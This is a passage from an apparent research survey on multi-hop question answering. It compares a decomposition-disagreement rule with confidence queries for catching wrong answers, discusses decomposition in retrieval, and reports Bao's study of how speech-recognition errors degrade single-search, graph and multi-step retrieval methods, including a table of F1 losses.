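The paper compares the rule with asking the model whether it is sure of its answer. One measure is how well each method separates wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-5.1 on HotpotQA, disagreement with the single-prompt decomposition scored 0.79, and asking the model whether it was sure scored 0.67. For Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle, another set of questions that need several facts, the share of wrong answers caught rose from 37 to 90 percent.

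The rule can't detect a mistake that appears in both of the model's answers. On CRAG, one of the six datasets, GPT-5.1 often repeated its mistakes this way, and asking the model whether it was sure worked better than the rule (0.74 against 0.67). Combining the two methods worked best, at 0.81. Disagreement is also a poor guide to the right answer, because both answers were wrong in 67 percent of the disagreements examined for the leading models. The single-prompt version of the rule also uses about 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

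### When the system has to search

Decomposition has a clearer advantage when a system has to find its own documents. *DeFT-RAG* points out that searching with only the complex question returns passages that match its wording. That question often doesn't name the bridge entity. For example, the question about the nature reserve doesn't contain the word "bonobo", so an ordinary search is unlikely to find the paragraph about bonobos.

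Retrieving more passages barely helped Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model, which scored 38.4 F1 with 10 passages from a Wikipedia search and 39.1 with 500. Adding the two necessary paragraphs, which the search had missed, to the 500 raised the score to 53.1. A system that answers a sub-question first can use the answer, such as the name of an animal, in its next search.

Lee and Lim point out that this only works if the next sub-question includes the name. A bad decomposition can therefore recreate the original problem. Comparison questions benefit less because they already contain both names.

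### Speech-recognition errors

Errors in names should especially affect multi-step systems if their later searches depend on those names. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, tested this with spoken questions. A speech synthesiser read out 1,000 questions from each of three datasets in four English accents, and a speech-recognition program turned the recordings back into text. Unlike the edits in a contrast set, transcription errors change the question the system receives without changing the correct answer.

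Bao compared four ways of finding documents. The simplest is a single search. A second method, HippoRAG2, uses a graph that links documents through the names they share. Either method can also run in several steps, where a language model writes a sentence of reasoning and a new search query, up to three times. The table compares F1 for the original text with F1 for the Nigerian-accented recordings, which had the most recognition errors:

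| Dataset and method | Original text | Recognised speech | Loss | Loss as share of original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, single search | 61.7 | 51.3 | 10.4 | 17 |
| HotpotQA, several steps | 63.8 | 52.3 | 11.5 | 18 |
| HotpotQA, graph | 71.1 | 59.5 | 11.6 | 16 |
| HotpotQA, graph and several steps | 73.0 | 58.8 | 14.2 | 19 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, single search | 46.8 | 33.1 | 13.7 | 29 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, several steps | 51.6 | 33.9 | 17.7 | 34 |
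| 2WikiMultihopQA, graph | 58.3 | 42.1 | 16.2 | 28 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, graph and several steps | 64.5 | 45.0 | 19.5 | 30 |
| MuSiQue, single search | 28.2 | 23.9 | 4.3 | 15 |
| MuSiQue, several steps | 30.6 | 24.3 | 6.3 | 21 |
| MuSiQue, graph | 35.5 | 28.7 | 6.8 | 19 |
| MuSiQue, graph and several steps | 38.1 | 30.9 | 7.2 | 19 |

Bao concludes that the more complex methods amplify recognition errors, because the combination of a graph and several steps loses 36 to 67 percent more points than a single search. Part of that difference arises because the combination starts from a higher score and so has more points to lose. As a share of the original score, the combination loses only slightly more than a single search on two of the datasets, and the graph alone loses slightly less. Adding several steps to a single search increases the proportional loss on all three datasets, so the evidence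 of amplification is most consistent for the use of several steps.

Someone choosing a system would care more about the scores that remain. The multi-step methods are still more accurate than a single search on every dataset in the table, except on HotpotQA with the graph, where the extra steps raise the score by 1.9 points on the original text but lower it by 0.7 on recognised speech.

Damaged names are the main cause. On 2WikiMultihopQA, they occurred in 87 to 96 percent of the cases where a method answered the original question correctly but the recognised one incorrectly. One question mentions the film *Hanuman Patal Vijay*, which became "Honourable Peter Vijay" in the Nigerian-accented version. The graph method still earned partial credit because "Vijay" led it to the right part of the graph. When several steps were added, the language model built its next query around "Honourable Peter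 Vijay" and lost that clue. In the US-accented version, only one letter was wrong, with "Patil" for "Patal". The two methods without extra steps still answered correctly, but both multi-step methods lost a third of their score.

Further searches can also repair an error, since a retrieved passage can contain the correct name and the model can use it in the next query. On HotpotQA, the loss fell from 10.4 points with one search step to 9.6 with two, but rose to 11.5 with three. Replacing each damaged name with the most similar-sounding one in the document collection recovered only 4 to 11 percent of the loss on 2WikiMultihopQA.

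The recordings were synthetic, with one voice per accent, and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers. A stronger language model might recognise a garbled name before searching for it. The multi-step methods also differ from ModularQA because their language model still has the recognised question in its input when it writes each query. ModularQA's span extractor receives only the sub-question, so if the generator copied a garbled name into the sub-question, the extractor would have no other information about the correct name.
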